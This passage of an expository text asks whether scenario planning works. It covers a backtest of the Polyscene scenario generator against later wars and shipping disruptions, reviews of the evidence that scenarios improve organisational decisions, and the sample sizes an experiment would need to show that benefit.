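Scenarios without probabilities can't be graded this way, but their writers can still check whether they included what happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues ran this check on *Polyscene*, their program for generating scenarios. They gave it the relationships among six countries as of January 2021 and let it combine up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that had gone to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

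These results are better than they might look, because a program could catch every war simply by putting all 15 pairs at war. But Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules for what can lead to what after the events happened, so knowing about the wars could have influenced those rules even though the starting data stopped in 2021. A fairer test would be to publish the scenarios now and check them in 2031.

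The main benefit planners claim for scenarios is better decisions rather than coverage, partly because scenarios counter overconfidence and tunnel vision. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. Oliver (2023), in Futures & Foresight Science, reports academic concerns that practitioners developed the methods without much theory, and that the evidence of organisations successfully using scenarios in their strategy "remains tenuous".

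The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies on what kinds of scenario suit which settings, what helps an organisation to use them, and how they influence its decisions. It found useful lessons but called for further research on a broader base of evidence. Case studies can show that managers discussed a scenario and then changed a plan, but not what they would have done without it. Organisations with the resources for months of scenario work also probably differ from others in many ways that affect their results.

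Derbyshire (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, says that evidence is urgently needed, and more so since the coronavirus pandemic. An experiment can assign people at random to plan with or without scenarios, so that differences between those who choose to use scenarios and those who do not do not bias the results. However, experiments are usually less realistic than actual planning. An hour-long exercise with students and an imaginary company can test whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves, but not whether scenarios will help a ministry handle the next ten years better.

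An experiment to test whether scenarios improve real decisions would have to be large. Suppose 50% of major decisions turn out well without scenarios and 60% do with them, which would be an impressive benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 400 independent decisions in each group, and they would have to wait years for the outcomes. Few governments make that many comparable decisions about AI. Researchers could more realistically measure an earlier result, such as whether officials who had used scenarios noticed more ways for a policy to fail, and then check which of those failures occurred.
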